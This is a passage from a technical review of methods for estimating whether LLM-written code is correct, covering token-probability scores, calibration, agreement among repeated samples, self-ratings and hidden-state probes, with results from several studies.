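| GPT-4o | 0.729 / 0.768 | 0.638 / 0.653 | 0.646 / 0.706 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.757 / 0.779 | 0.572 / 0.632 | 0.678 / 0.687 |

Minimum negentropy beat sequence probability in all 15 combinations and was the best of the five token scores in 12 of them. Minimum token probability was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.705 to 0.783 in Python, 0.599 to 0.705 in Java and 0.602 to 0.679 in SQL. The probability margin had an AUROC of 0.554 to 0.762 in Python, but was as low as 0.525 in Java and 0.517 in SQL. Average negentropy, the counterpart of mean entropy, had an AUROC of 0.528 to 0.776 across the three languages.

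The gap was widest for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Python, where the model solved 91% of the problems. Sequence probability was not much better than guessing there, but the uncertainty at the most uncertain position was still useful. These models are now well behind the best available, so the size of the gap may be different for newer models.

Bouchard and colleagues suggest that token scores do poorly on SQL because its syntax is so restricted that the model assigns high probabilities whether or not the query is correct. But token scores did at least as badly on Java on average, so SQL's syntax can't be the whole explanation. For Java, they suggest that much of a program is boilerplate, such as class declarations and type annotations, which would leave less variation for any score to use. Their main method, functional entropy, compares repeated answers and usually ranked programs better than any token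 score.

### Turning a score into a probability of correctness

Raw token probabilities are poorly calibrated, so a team can't use them directly to flag, for example, every change with less than a 90% chance of being correct. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros et al., 2024), an early study, tested three models that are now long out of date, including GPT-3.5. When a completed line's average token probability was above 90%, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time.

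The usual measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error. It sorts outputs into groups by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Spiess and colleagues found errors from 0.09 to 0.73 for raw scores based on token probabilities.

A standard correction is Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past outputs whose correctness is known:

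estimated probability of correctness = 1 / (1 + e^−(ws + b)),

where s is the original score and the fitting procedure chooses w and b. Averaged over all the scores in the study, including some that came from asking the model, this cut the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03.

Much of that improvement can be useless to a reviewer. GPT-3.5 completed about 33% of the lines correctly, so a system that assigned every line a probability of 0.33 would have almost no calibration error, but its scores wouldn't show which lines to check. Platt scaling produces nearly this result when the original score carries little information, which Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". On bug repair, scaling gave almost no improvement over assigning every patch the average success rate.

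The correction also depends on the task. When the researchers fitted the curve on line completion and applied it to writing whole functions, the calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.54. A team that moves its agent from small fixes to new features would probably need to fit the curve again. Scaling could need more than 64 labelled examples before it helped, and the results kept improving as the number of examples rose into the hundreds.

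Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, argue that earlier scores worked poorly on bug repair because they covered the whole sequence. A model that fixes a bug often reprints most of the original code and changes only a few tokens. Copying is easy, so nearly all the probabilities are close to 1, and averaging them hides any low probabilities in the edit.

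They tested this on 14 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and three tasks: fixing 777 bugs, fixing 1,041 vulnerabilities and making the changes requested in 900 review comments. In bug repair, minimum token probability had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.26 to 0.45, compared with 0.13 to 0.39 for the whole-sequence scores. After Platt scaling, its estimates fell in five to nine of ten equal confidence ranges, while the whole-sequence scores fell in two or three at most, and for several models only one.

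A team has more thresholds to choose from when the estimates cover a wider range. For CodeLlama-70B's bug fixes, the whole-sequence scores gave no estimated chance of correctness above 44%, so a rule that accepted only fixes with an estimate of at least 70% would have rejected all of them. Scores that focused on the least likely tokens supported thresholds up to 73%.

In these figures, a fix counts as correct only if it matches the developers' version exactly, apart from spacing. This strict test probably favours minimum token probability. When two fixes are equally good, a model may split its probability between them and then write the one that doesn't match. The low probability would then correctly predict a mismatch even though the code has no fault.

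Lin and colleagues also judged vulnerability repairs by whether each fix resolved the original static-analysis warning without causing another, and the results give some support to this concern. By this measure, the rank correlation for minimum token probability was only 0.00 to 0.18. Minimum token probability still had the best calibration overall, but its scores collapsed into a single confidence range for two of the 14 models, compared with 8 and 11 models for the two whole-sequence scores. A static-analysis tool doesn't catch every vulnerability either, but these results give little reason to rely on token probabilities for finding insecure patches.

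The ranking reversed for changes requested by reviewers, where whole-sequence scores had slightly higher rank correlations (0.32 to 0.49, compared with 0.25 to 0.48). Lin and colleagues think this is because a reviewer's comment often allows several correct edits. A low-probability token may then reflect a choice among those edits instead of a likely mistake. The best score therefore depends on how many acceptable answers the task has, and open-ended feature work is probably more like addressing review comments than fixing a specific warning.

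Calibration was also worse on this task. Even for minimum token probability, the error was generally above 0.14. Fitting separate curves to groups of similar examples helped. When an edit counted as correct if it brought the code closer to the developers' version, nine of the 14 models reached an error of 0.10 or less. The researchers chose the grouping settings that worked best on the test data, so these results are somewhat optimistic. For two models they checked, 20% to 40% of the test examples were enough to find settings that worked about as well.

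### Why confident code can be wrong

Spiess and colleagues found that the models were well calibrated for single tokens but poorly calibrated for whole lines and programs. Both can be true because a token probability estimates what usually comes next in similar text, while correctness depends on what the program does when it runs. Typical code is often correct, so probability and correctness are related, but a common pattern can get a high probability even when it is wrong for the task.

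In one example from the same study, GPT-3.5 completed a function that clears jobs from a list. It wrote a buggy line that keeps every job whose tag differs from the given one, and assigned the line's tokens an average probability of 91%. The line looks like ordinary Python. The unsafe YAML parser in the archive-import task is a similar case, since a parser's default setting is probably more common in public code than its safe one.

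A wrong decision can also make the tokens after it look certain, because each probability depends on everything written so far. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had to write code that runs the shortest available task first. The model planned to put every task in a queue ordered by processing time, and its code then ignored the start times, so it could run a task before it had arrived. When the researchers capitalised the problem description irregularly, the model planned to track the current time and consider only tasks that had arrived.

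They don't give the token probabilities for these programs, but in this example the uncertainty could be in the plan, where the model chose between the two approaches. Once it had chosen the queue, the code followed naturally. A score computed only from an agent's submitted code could miss uncertainty in the plan.

Harmless choices cause the opposite problem by raising the entropy of correct programs. Lin and colleagues tried to reduce this noise by giving more weight to tokens that received heavy attention from later tokens. The weighted score was no better overall than plain minimum token probability, so how much a token influences later text doesn't seem to be a good guide to whether it matters for correctness.

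Recent results show how much these problems limit the scores. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared correct and incorrect programs by OpenCoder, a code model, on an extended version of MBPP. The two groups overlapped substantially in both average entropy and the average over the most uncertain 10% of tokens, and failing programs often had low entropy. Focusing on the most uncertain tokens therefore doesn't solve the problem when the model is confident throughout. Top-5 entropy also performed poorly on MBPP in *Code Is More Than Text*, with an AUROC no higher than 0.616 for any model.

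*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used entropy to select which of the model's hidden states to give a classifier, expecting high-entropy positions to contain the most information about correctness. The study concluded that high entropy alone was not enough to identify the important positions, and that low-entropy positions could also contain useful information.

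If early uncertainty predicted failure, a system could stop a failing attempt before generating the rest of it. Liu, Song and colleagues tested this using the first 30% to 40% of the generated tokens, with three open-weight models and two Python benchmarks. Their text gives an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60 for each measure of uncertainty, but their results table lists values from 0.43 to 0.48. The table's correlations are weak and not statistically significant, but they agree with the lower figures, since failed programs had slightly lower early entropy than successful ones. On either set of figures, early uncertainty alone is nearly useless for predicting failure.

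A logistic regression combining several early measures did better, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69. That might justify generating a second attempt, but it is a poor basis for discarding the first. Results were similar whether or not the model wrote a plan before the code. Qwen2.5-Coder's early tokens tended to have low entropy even in programs that failed, and errors were more likely to arise further on, so low entropy at the start is not a good reason to skip reading the rest.

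## Comparing repeated answers and asking the model to rate itself

Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to request the same program several times and check whether the answers behave alike. This method needs only the model's text, not its token probabilities.

The software first generates the program to submit, then samples several more from the same prompt at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ. It groups the programs that behave alike and uses the groups to compute a risk score, which is higher when the programs disagree more.

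### From groups to a score

Bouchard and colleagues sampled ten extra programs per problem, which makes 11 with the original. Suppose that seven of them behave one way, three behave another way, and one differs from all the rest. Functional entropy applies the entropy formula to the groups instead of to tokens:

−(7/11 × ln 7/11 + 3/11 × ln 3/11 + 1/11 × ln 1/11) = 0.86.

The highest possible value is ln 11, or 2.40, which occurs when all 11 programs behave differently. Dividing 0.86 by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a normalised confidence of 0.64.

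A simpler score, the functional equivalence rate, is the share of the extra programs that behave like the submitted one. It is 0.6 if the submitted program is one of the seven, 0.2 if it is one of the three, and 0 if it behaves like none of the others. Functional entropy is the same in all three cases because it measures how uncertain the model is about the task. A team choosing between two attempts at the same task can therefore use the equivalence rate but not functional entropy.

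### Deciding whether two programs are alike

Comparing the text of two programs is quick but can mislead. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two functions, one that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. They can differ by a single character, `>` or `<`, so measures of text similarity score them as nearly identical. But two correct sorting programs may have little text in common.

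Methods for comparing repeated answers in ordinary prose often use a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bouchard and colleagues found that such a model can't reliably tell apart programs that do different things. For more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, it put all 11 programs in one group, which makes the entropy zero whether the code is right or wrong. The model's raw probabilities of contradiction were still somewhat useful, with an AUROC of about 0.70 in Python, so the grouping discarded much of the information.

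Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual values. At a line such as `if age > 60`, the tool follows both branches and records the condition and the resulting values for each. Two programs are grouped together if they produce the same results under the same conditions, up to a set depth. The tool had ten seconds to find an input on which two programs differed, and if it found none, they went into the same group. Programs too complicated to analyse in that time can therefore be grouped together even if they behave differently.

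Sharma and David sampled five answers per problem from a version of GPT-3.5. The correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests passed was between −0.49 and −0.56, depending on problem difficulty, compared with −0.01 to −0.04 for the original natural-language method. When they ignored the token probabilities and counted each answer equally, the correlation was still −0.47 to −0.51, so most of the information came from how the answers were grouped.

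Running the programs on the same inputs is a more direct test. It doesn't require the correct outputs, because it only checks whether the programs agree. The inputs must be able to expose errors, since a program that mishandles empty lists can look correct until it is run on one. Ren and colleagues use up to 20 inputs per task. By default, half are edge cases such as zero, −1 or an empty string, and half are typical examples suggested by a model.

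Two programs that both time out count as different, because neither produced an output to compare. In one task, a model repeatedly wrote a correct program that was far too slow for large inputs, so the uncertainty score was high. A reviewer would probably want to see that program anyway.

Bouchard and colleagues instead used a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether two programs would always give the same outputs. This is useful when the code depends on a private database or on software that isn't installed. They ran some of the programs to check the groups formed from these judgements. In 93% to 97% of the groups with more than one program, all the programs had matching results. The more common error was separating programs that belonged together, which affected 10% to 18% of the Python answers and at most 45% of the SQL ones. This error makes the generating model look less certain than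 it is.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the five models in their study.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.829–0.859 | 0.628–0.701 | 0.674–0.840 |
| Functional equivalence rate | 0.826–0.867 | 0.616–0.690 | 0.657–0.782 |
| Text similarity (CodeBLEU) | 0.744–0.813 | 0.658–0.690 | not supported |
| Entropy from natural language inference | 0.50–0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
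| Minimum token negentropy | 0.766–0.797 | 0.632–0.674 | 0.623–0.712 |

Functional entropy, the equivalence rate and a score that counts the groups are related, and one of these three had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Text similarity had the highest in one combination, minimum token probability in one and a self-rating in two. In Python, functional entropy was fairly well calibrated without a fitted curve, with a calibration error of 0.04 to 0.15.

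The advantage nearly disappears in Java. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python competition problems but 53% of the Java problems, even though the Java problems are translations of basic exercises. Some of the Java failures may therefore come from faulty tests or missing details in the tasks, which would pull every score's AUROC towards 0.5.

Ten extra answers cost about ten times as much as the original. For GPT-4o in Python, one answer cost 0.4 cents, ten more cost 3.6 cents, and the judge added between 0.2 and 1.0 cents. In most settings, five extra answers gave an AUROC within 0.02 of the AUROC from ten, so a team could halve the cost with little loss.

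### What disagreement proves

Most of these scores are rules of thumb, but disagreement between programs also sets a minimum for the error rate. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define two quantities for a task:

- The error, E, is the chance that a randomly sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input.
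- The incoherence, I, is the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input.

If each input has only one right output, then whenever two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most E + E, where E is the error rate of a single program. The disagreement rate I is therefore at most 2E, so E ≥ I/2. For example, if two programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%. This is only a lower bound, so programs that never disagree could all be right or all be wrong.

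Valentin and colleagues tested this with 16 models, ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks where they observed an error, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. These rates count tasks, although the researchers describe the result as finding about two-thirds of incorrect programs without false positives. If nine of ten programs are right and one is wrong, the task counts as a successful detection, but flagging the one program submitted for review would probably be a false alarm. The guarantee also fails when a request allows several right outputs, such as a list in any order.

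Sampling more programs reveals more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate was 40% with two programs, 64% with five, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the detection rate from 54% to 81% with almost no extra computation. But a higher temperature can also introduce errors that the submitted program doesn't have, and detecting those also raises the rate.

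### Measuring how much programs disagree

Sorting programs into groups treats a difference on one input the same as a difference on every input. Code-MUE, the method from Ren and colleagues, instead samples 100 programs and records the share of inputs on which each pair behaves the same. It then divides the resulting 100-by-100 matrix by 100, so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and computes their entropy.

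When programs agree completely within their groups and never across them, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the programs. The example with groups of seven, three and one would again give 0.86. Two equal groups that never agree would give 0.69, but two that agree on 19 of 20 inputs would give only 0.12. Ren and colleagues then divide the score by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1.

Across eight models and four kinds of task, Code-MUE had the highest AUROC in 26 of 32 settings, with values from 0.54 to 0.92. The competing methods used text, embeddings, program length or token probabilities, so the study doesn't show that the eigenvalues improve on simpler ways of comparing outputs. It also labels tasks generously, counting a task as solved if at least one of the 100 programs passes. The AUROC therefore measures how well the score predicts whether the model can solve a task at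 all, but a submitted program can easily be faulty even when the model can solve the task.

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sort the existing methods by four design choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to recognise the same behaviour | Text, symbolic execution, running on inputs, or a model's judgement |
| What to combine | Only the sizes of the groups, or comparisons between pairs |
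| Which pairs to compare | All pairs, or the submitted program against the others |
| How to score a difference | All or nothing, or by degree |

They propose a score that measures how much the submitted program differs from the others. For each other group, the score adds that group's share of all the programs, multiplied by the share of inputs on which the group differs from the submitted program. Suppose the submitted program is one of the seven, the group of three differs from it on one input in ten, and the odd one out differs from every other program on all inputs. The score is 3/11 × 0.1 + 1/11 × 1, or 0.12. If the odd one out were the submitted program, the score would be 10/11, or 0.91.

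This score had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for four closed models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. For Claude Opus 4.5, its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.606 for incoherence and 0.687 for an entropy over groups chosen by a model.

The new design is unlikely to explain the gap between the new score and incoherence. Valentin and colleagues' definition of incoherence already depends on the share of inputs on which programs' outputs differ, although He and colleagues class it as all or nothing. When no program crashes, incoherence is exactly twice the all-pairs version of the new score, and doubling a score doesn't change its AUROC. Yet the all-pairs version reached an AUROC of 0.818 for the same model. The difference must come from something else, such as the handling of crashes, the choice of inputs or He and colleagues' implementation of incoherence.

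With GPT-4o mini, using three programs and three inputs per task gave an AUROC of 0.783 in about two seconds, compared with 0.844 for ten of each. The method normally creates inputs by altering the benchmark's own examples. Without those examples, the AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.787, which is probably closer to what a team could expect on new code. It fell to 0.668 on BigCodeBench, where tasks use real software libraries and often allow several valid outputs.

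### Comparing plans and running the model's own tests

Uncertainty can also be measured before the model writes any code. In *Code Is More Than Text*, the model first writes ten plans, each with six to ten numbered steps in plain language. Software matches the steps of each pair of plans and measures how much their wording overlaps, with less overlap meaning more risk. This could detect uncertainty about the overall approach that no longer shows in the tokens of the finished code. But word overlap is a crude test, since two plans can differ in one decisive word. The method also gives every program written for the same task the same score.

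In the same study, each model also wrote ten tests from the task description, and the share of these tests that its program failed was used as a risk score. For Qwen3-14B, this score had an AUROC of 0.822 on HumanEval and 0.730 on MBPP, compared with 0.729 and 0.570 for top-5 entropy. Some of the model's tests may be wrong, and they are separate from the hidden tests that determine whether a program is correct.

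The study combined three signals by ranking all programs on each one, rescaling the ranks to run from 0 to 1, and taking a weighted sum:

risk = 0.2 × token entropy + 0.4 × plan disagreement + 0.4 × failed self-written tests.

Averaged over five models and four benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method adapted from natural language. The three signals were only weakly correlated (0.10 to 0.22), which helps explain the gain. Because the formula uses ranks, a team that scores changes one at a time would need to keep earlier changes to rank each new one against.

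### Asking the model how sure it is

Self-ratings take only one extra question. For stated confidence, the model rates how likely its program is to be correct, as a level or a number. For P(True), the model answers whether the program is correct, and the software reads the probability the model gave the word "True". P(True) therefore needs access to log probabilities, while stated confidence works with any model.

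Bouchard and colleagues tested both on the same five models:

| Self-rating | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.597–0.795 | 0.548–0.623 | 0.535–0.739 |
| P(True) | 0.752–0.830 | 0.529–0.687 | 0.647–0.818 |

P(True) was usually better than stated confidence. For GPT-4o's SQL queries, it had an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.596 for stated confidence, and it also beat every score based on repeated answers. As in Wiryadi's yes-or-no questions about vulnerable functions, the probabilities contained information missing from the model's text. Neither rating was well calibrated on SQL, with calibration errors of 0.41 to 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.32 to 0.50 for P(True).

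Small models seem to be worse at stating their confidence. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* compared five methods on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. On HumanEval, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness had a strength of only 0.09 to 0.33. Mean token entropy had a stronger correlation for every model. The study's best method, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.84, measures the share of sampled programs that pass external tests. The study calls this P(True), but it is different from the self-rating of the same name. A team that has such tests can run them on the submitted program instead.

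The same study tested replacing uncertain programs with new samples until a probe's uncertainty estimate fell below a threshold. On 155 BigCodeBench tasks, this lowered the share of correct programs by three to four percentage points for two models and raised it by six for the third. On HumanEval, it lowered the share for all three models, but there were only 31 problems and the smallest drop was a single problem. A high uncertainty score is therefore a better reason to test or read a program than to replace it with another sample.

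### When every answer contains the same mistake

All these methods can miss a fault that the model repeats. One HumanEval task asks for the even digits between two numbers. Ren and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder kept returning even numbers instead, including 10 and 12. The prompt included an example from 2 to 8, which fitted both readings. The samples agreed so closely that the uncertainty was only 0.05, yet none passed the tests. Asking for plans or tests would probably not have helped, because a model that misreads the request can repeat the mistake in every plan and write a test that expects 12.

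Valentin and colleagues found that when the programs showed no disagreement, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. Agreement is some evidence that a program is correct, but when programs agreed, the error on MBPP was only a little more than a third lower. Sampling from several models might avoid some shared mistakes, though the Django patches show that different agents can also make the same mistake.

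Agreement between answers is even weaker evidence of security. Two versions of the Java archive importer, one using the safe YAML parser and the other the unsafe one, would give the same results on ordinary archives. Only a malicious archive would make their results differ, and a generator of typical inputs and edge cases is unlikely to produce one. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that code with low functional entropy may still be vulnerable.

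### When each answer is an agent run

Most of these experiments used short, self-contained functions or queries. With a coding agent, each extra answer requires another full run. Generating answers takes much longer than comparing them. In Ren and colleagues' timings for 100 short programs, generation took 51.5 of the 55.4 seconds and running the programs took less than 0.1. Five extra runs would make a change cost about six times as much to produce, and the money might be better spent on a careful review.

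Agent runs are also harder to compare. Two runs may edit different files or split the work into different functions, so there may be no single function to run on shared inputs. Comparing the runs on the project's existing tests instead would show little disagreement, because an agent usually keeps working until its change passes them.

Ren and colleagues suggest comparing one function or method at a time. They sampled 20 versions of a class from Requests, a Python library for web requests, and applied Code-MUE to one of its methods. The uncertainty was 0.09, and 18 of the 20 versions of the method were correct. This is only one example, and the approach requires every version to have a method with the same purpose and interface.

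Keeping the files and command outputs from the original run and resampling only the final edit would take less compute than repeating the whole run. But this would miss any mistake in the agent's investigation, since every sample would start from the same misunderstanding. Asking the model for several plans at the start, or for a P(True) rating of the finished change, would also avoid repeating the run. However, results on short functions are weak evidence that either method would work for a change spread over several files.

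## Reading correctness and security from hidden states

Repeating an agent run takes a lot of computation, but a probe needs only one answer. The model already computes hidden states for every token, so reading one of them adds almost no computation. Most of the work is in training the probe beforehand on programs known to be right or wrong. Probing also requires access to the model's internals.

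### Building a probe

For *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used Qwen3-4B to generate one program for each of 444 LiveCodeBench problems.

1. Run the tests to label each program. About 40% passed.
2. Choose a layer and a token position. Di Cicco read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, in the top eight of 36 layers. Each hidden state is a list of 2,560 numbers.
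3. Compress the list. With more numbers than programs, a classifier could easily fit chance patterns. Di Cicco put all the numbers on the same scale and kept only the combinations that account for 95% of their variation.
4. Fit a logistic regression: probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the compressed hidden state and w holds one weight for each of its numbers. This is the same curve as in Platt scaling, but with many inputs instead of one score.
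5. Measure the AUROC on programs left out of training. Di Cicco held out 20% and repeated the procedure with 50 random splits.

The average AUROC was 0.881. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training part of each split, because picking the layer that did best on the test programs would inflate the result. The choice mattered little here, since the eight layers scored between 0.873 and 0.878 in cross-validation.

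Splitting data randomly into training and test sets is safe only when each task appears once. If a dataset has ten attempts at every task and eight attempts at one task land in the training set, the probe can learn to recognise a task that the model usually fails and predict failure for the other two attempts, without learning anything about faults. All attempts at a task therefore have to go in the same set. Code from real repositories has to be split by project, because projects often contain near-copies of the same function.

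A team can check for such a leak by giving each task a random label, applying it to all ten attempts and retraining the probe. Because these labels are unrelated to correctness, an AUROC well above 0.5 on the test programs means that the probe is recognising tasks from training. Random labels also help with a problem that *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) describes, where a high score partly reflects the probe's own capacity to learn a task rather than what the hidden states contain. If a large probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is only weak evidence about the model.

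### How well probes rank whole programs

Thomas Klassert's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested probes on four open-weight models that each wrote ten programs per problem. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, which uses programming contest problems, and the short-instruction version of BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve using libraries. The data split kept all programs for the same problem together. The table shows the AUROC of probes on the final layer.

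| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token of the response | LiveCodeBench, last token of the code | BigCodeBench, last token of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.903 | 0.684 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.861 | 0.637 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.798 | 0.891 | 0.638 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.817 | 0.854 | 0.731 |

The often-quoted 0.90 is therefore the best case. Most business software is more like BigCodeBench than programming contest problems, so a team should probably expect results closer to the last column.

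More elaborate probes brought no consistent gain. Decision trees and small neural networks performed about equally well, and combining the hidden states of two tokens helped in some settings and hurt in others. Klassert trained a recurrent network on the hidden states of every token from the start of the code onward. It beat the best single-token probe in one of eight settings, by 0.001. Keeping only the states at line breaks helped in three settings, all on BigCodeBench, by at most 0.027. The hidden states of late tokens already incorporate the preceding text, so the earlier states may add more noise than information.

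The position of the token matters more than the type of probe. When Klassert trained and tested probes on tokens drawn at random from the whole program, the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder fell to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench and 0.58 on BigCodeBench. A monitor that reads an agent's hidden states at arbitrary moments would probably lose accuracy too.

One experiment in the thesis compares a probe with the model's output probabilities on the same data. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), and converted it to a skill score:

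skill = 1 − (Brier score of the method) / (Brier score of always predicting the average success rate).

A skill of 0 means no improvement over predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-Coder's answers to LiveCodeBench problems, the probe reached 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the best method for recalibrating the output probabilities and 0.38 for Platt scaling. This dataset includes responses that contain no program, which may be easy for a probe on the last token to detect, so the probe's advantage could be smaller on finished code.

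### What a probe may be reading

A probe learns whatever separates passing programs from failing ones in its training data, which may be something other than the faults. The most important alternative is task difficulty. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy task, nine of which pass, and ten at a hard task, one of which passes. There are 100 ways to pair a failing attempt with a passing one. A score based only on whether the task is easy or hard ranks 81 of these pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90, even though it can't distinguish between two attempts at the same task.

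Di Cicco's result has to be of this type. At the end of the prompt, the hidden state is the same for every attempt at a task, so the probe can predict how likely the model is to succeed but can't identify which attempt failed. The table from Klassert's thesis suggests that difficulty also explains much of the success of probes that read finished code. On LiveCodeBench, reading the hidden state at the first token of the response gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86, and reading it after the completed program added only 0.04 to 0.09.

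Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested this more directly. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs the models had written were correct, and read the hidden state just before each model answered yes or no. The probes therefore read the generating model while it was judging the code, not while it was writing it. The methods for predicting correctness carried over from one benchmark to another largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. They had only limited ability to rank programs written for the same problem.

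Difficulty isn't the only thing a probe can pick up by accident. These checks would separate the main possibilities:

| What the probe may be reading | Check |
|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Compute the AUROC only between attempts at the same task |
| Topic or project | Leave whole topics or projects out of training |
| Length | See how well length alone predicts correctness, then remove its effect from the hidden states |
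| Coding style | Rename variables and reformat the code, and see whether the scores change |
| Anything visible in the text | Train an ordinary text classifier on the same labels |

Di Cicco checked the effect of length and found that the number of tokens in the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then subtracted a linear fit on prompt length from each of the 2,560 numbers, which lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. Most of the signal therefore doesn't come from a linear effect of length. The study has no similar check for difficulty. LiveCodeBench labels its problems easy, medium or hard, and these labels alone might predict success quite well.

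Another approach reduces the effect of problem difficulty during training. For each problem with both a passing and a failing program, researchers subtract one program's hidden state from the other's, which cancels much of what the two share, including topic and difficulty. They then find the direction along which these differences vary most and score new programs by how far their hidden states lie along it. Campos and colleagues included this method in their comparison, so differencing alone did not solve the problem of ranking programs within a task. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) investigates how such directions depend on how researchers construct them, the wording of the prompt and the hidden state they read.

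### Moving a probe to other tasks

A team will usually train a probe on code it has labels for and then apply it to other code. Klassert trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other. The table gives the result for the best of six choices of token positions, so it is slightly optimistic. The table also gives the change from the best probe trained on the target benchmark.

| Model | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
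|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.648 (−0.036) | 0.824 (−0.079) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.597 (−0.056) | 0.734 (−0.127) |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.584 (−0.057) | 0.777 (−0.114) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.615 (−0.116) | 0.741 (−0.113) |

AUROC falls more in the second direction for three of the four models, but it ends up lower in the first, where a probe trained on contest problems is only modestly better than guessing on code that uses libraries.

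Changing the topic within BigCodeBench lowered performance much less than changing benchmarks did. Klassert left one domain at a time, such as networking or cryptography, out of training and tested the probe on the tasks that used it. The average loss over seven domains was at most 0.022 for every model, and Nemotron's probes did slightly better on the unfamiliar domains than on the ordinary test set. Klassert interprets these results as a sign that probes generalise reasonably well. But a team that moves from a public benchmark to its own repository changes the type of task, the length of the code and the way people write requests, so the losses between benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a probe would perform there.

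Campos and colleagues looked for a more reliable part of the hidden state. They copied part of the hidden state from one program into the model's processing of another, and checked whether the model's yes-or-no answer changed to match its answer for the first program. By repeating this with many pairs, they learned a small set of directions that controls the answer. They then trained a probe on those directions alone to predict whether the model's answer about a program could be trusted.

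For Qwen3-Coder, this probe had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and 0.09 higher when the programs were in a different language from the training data. It also beat the best of the other methods by 0.04 on average. The advantage didn't appear consistently for gpt-oss-20b, and no method for judging verdicts transferred reliably between benchmarks. The method may help a team whose model works in several languages, but the team would still need labelled examples of its own kind of task.

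A new model also needs a new probe, because models arrange information differently in their hidden states. A team that upgrades its coding model every few months would have to collect labels and retrain the probe each time.

### Finding the faulty line

A score for a whole program doesn't show the reviewer where the fault is. Probes can score individual lines, but training them requires a label for every line. Klassert had another model repair each failing LiveCodeBench program with as few edits as possible, kept the first repair that passed the tests, and labelled the lines it had changed as faulty. In a manual check of 100 samples, the labels matched the bug's location in nearly 90% of them.

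On a mixture of correct and incorrect programs, the line probes had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76, but flagging lines based on their scores worked badly because few lines are faulty. For Qwen3-Coder, 13.5% of lines counted as faulty, and the highest F1 score was 0.32, even at the best threshold. Flagging every line would give an F1 of 0.24. When the data was limited to programs with at most three faulty lines, about 1% of Qwen3-Coder's lines were faulty and no probe had an F1 above 0.09.

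The thesis's most quoted line-level result comes from an easier setting, where every program is already known to be wrong. The probe ranked each program's lines by risk, and a program counted as a hit if at least one of the three lines ranked riskiest was faulty.

| Model | Lines labelled faulty | Top-three hit rate, probe | Top-three hit rate, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 42% | 81% | 59% |
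| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 71% | 38% |

Picking three lines at random would already find a faulty one in 59% of these programs, which makes the 81% less impressive. The improvement over random selection is larger for GPT-OSS-20B, even though its hit rate is lower. Klassert proposes a two-stage process in which one probe selects suspicious programs and another points to lines within them. But the first probe would also select some correct programs, and the second would still highlight three lines in each of those.

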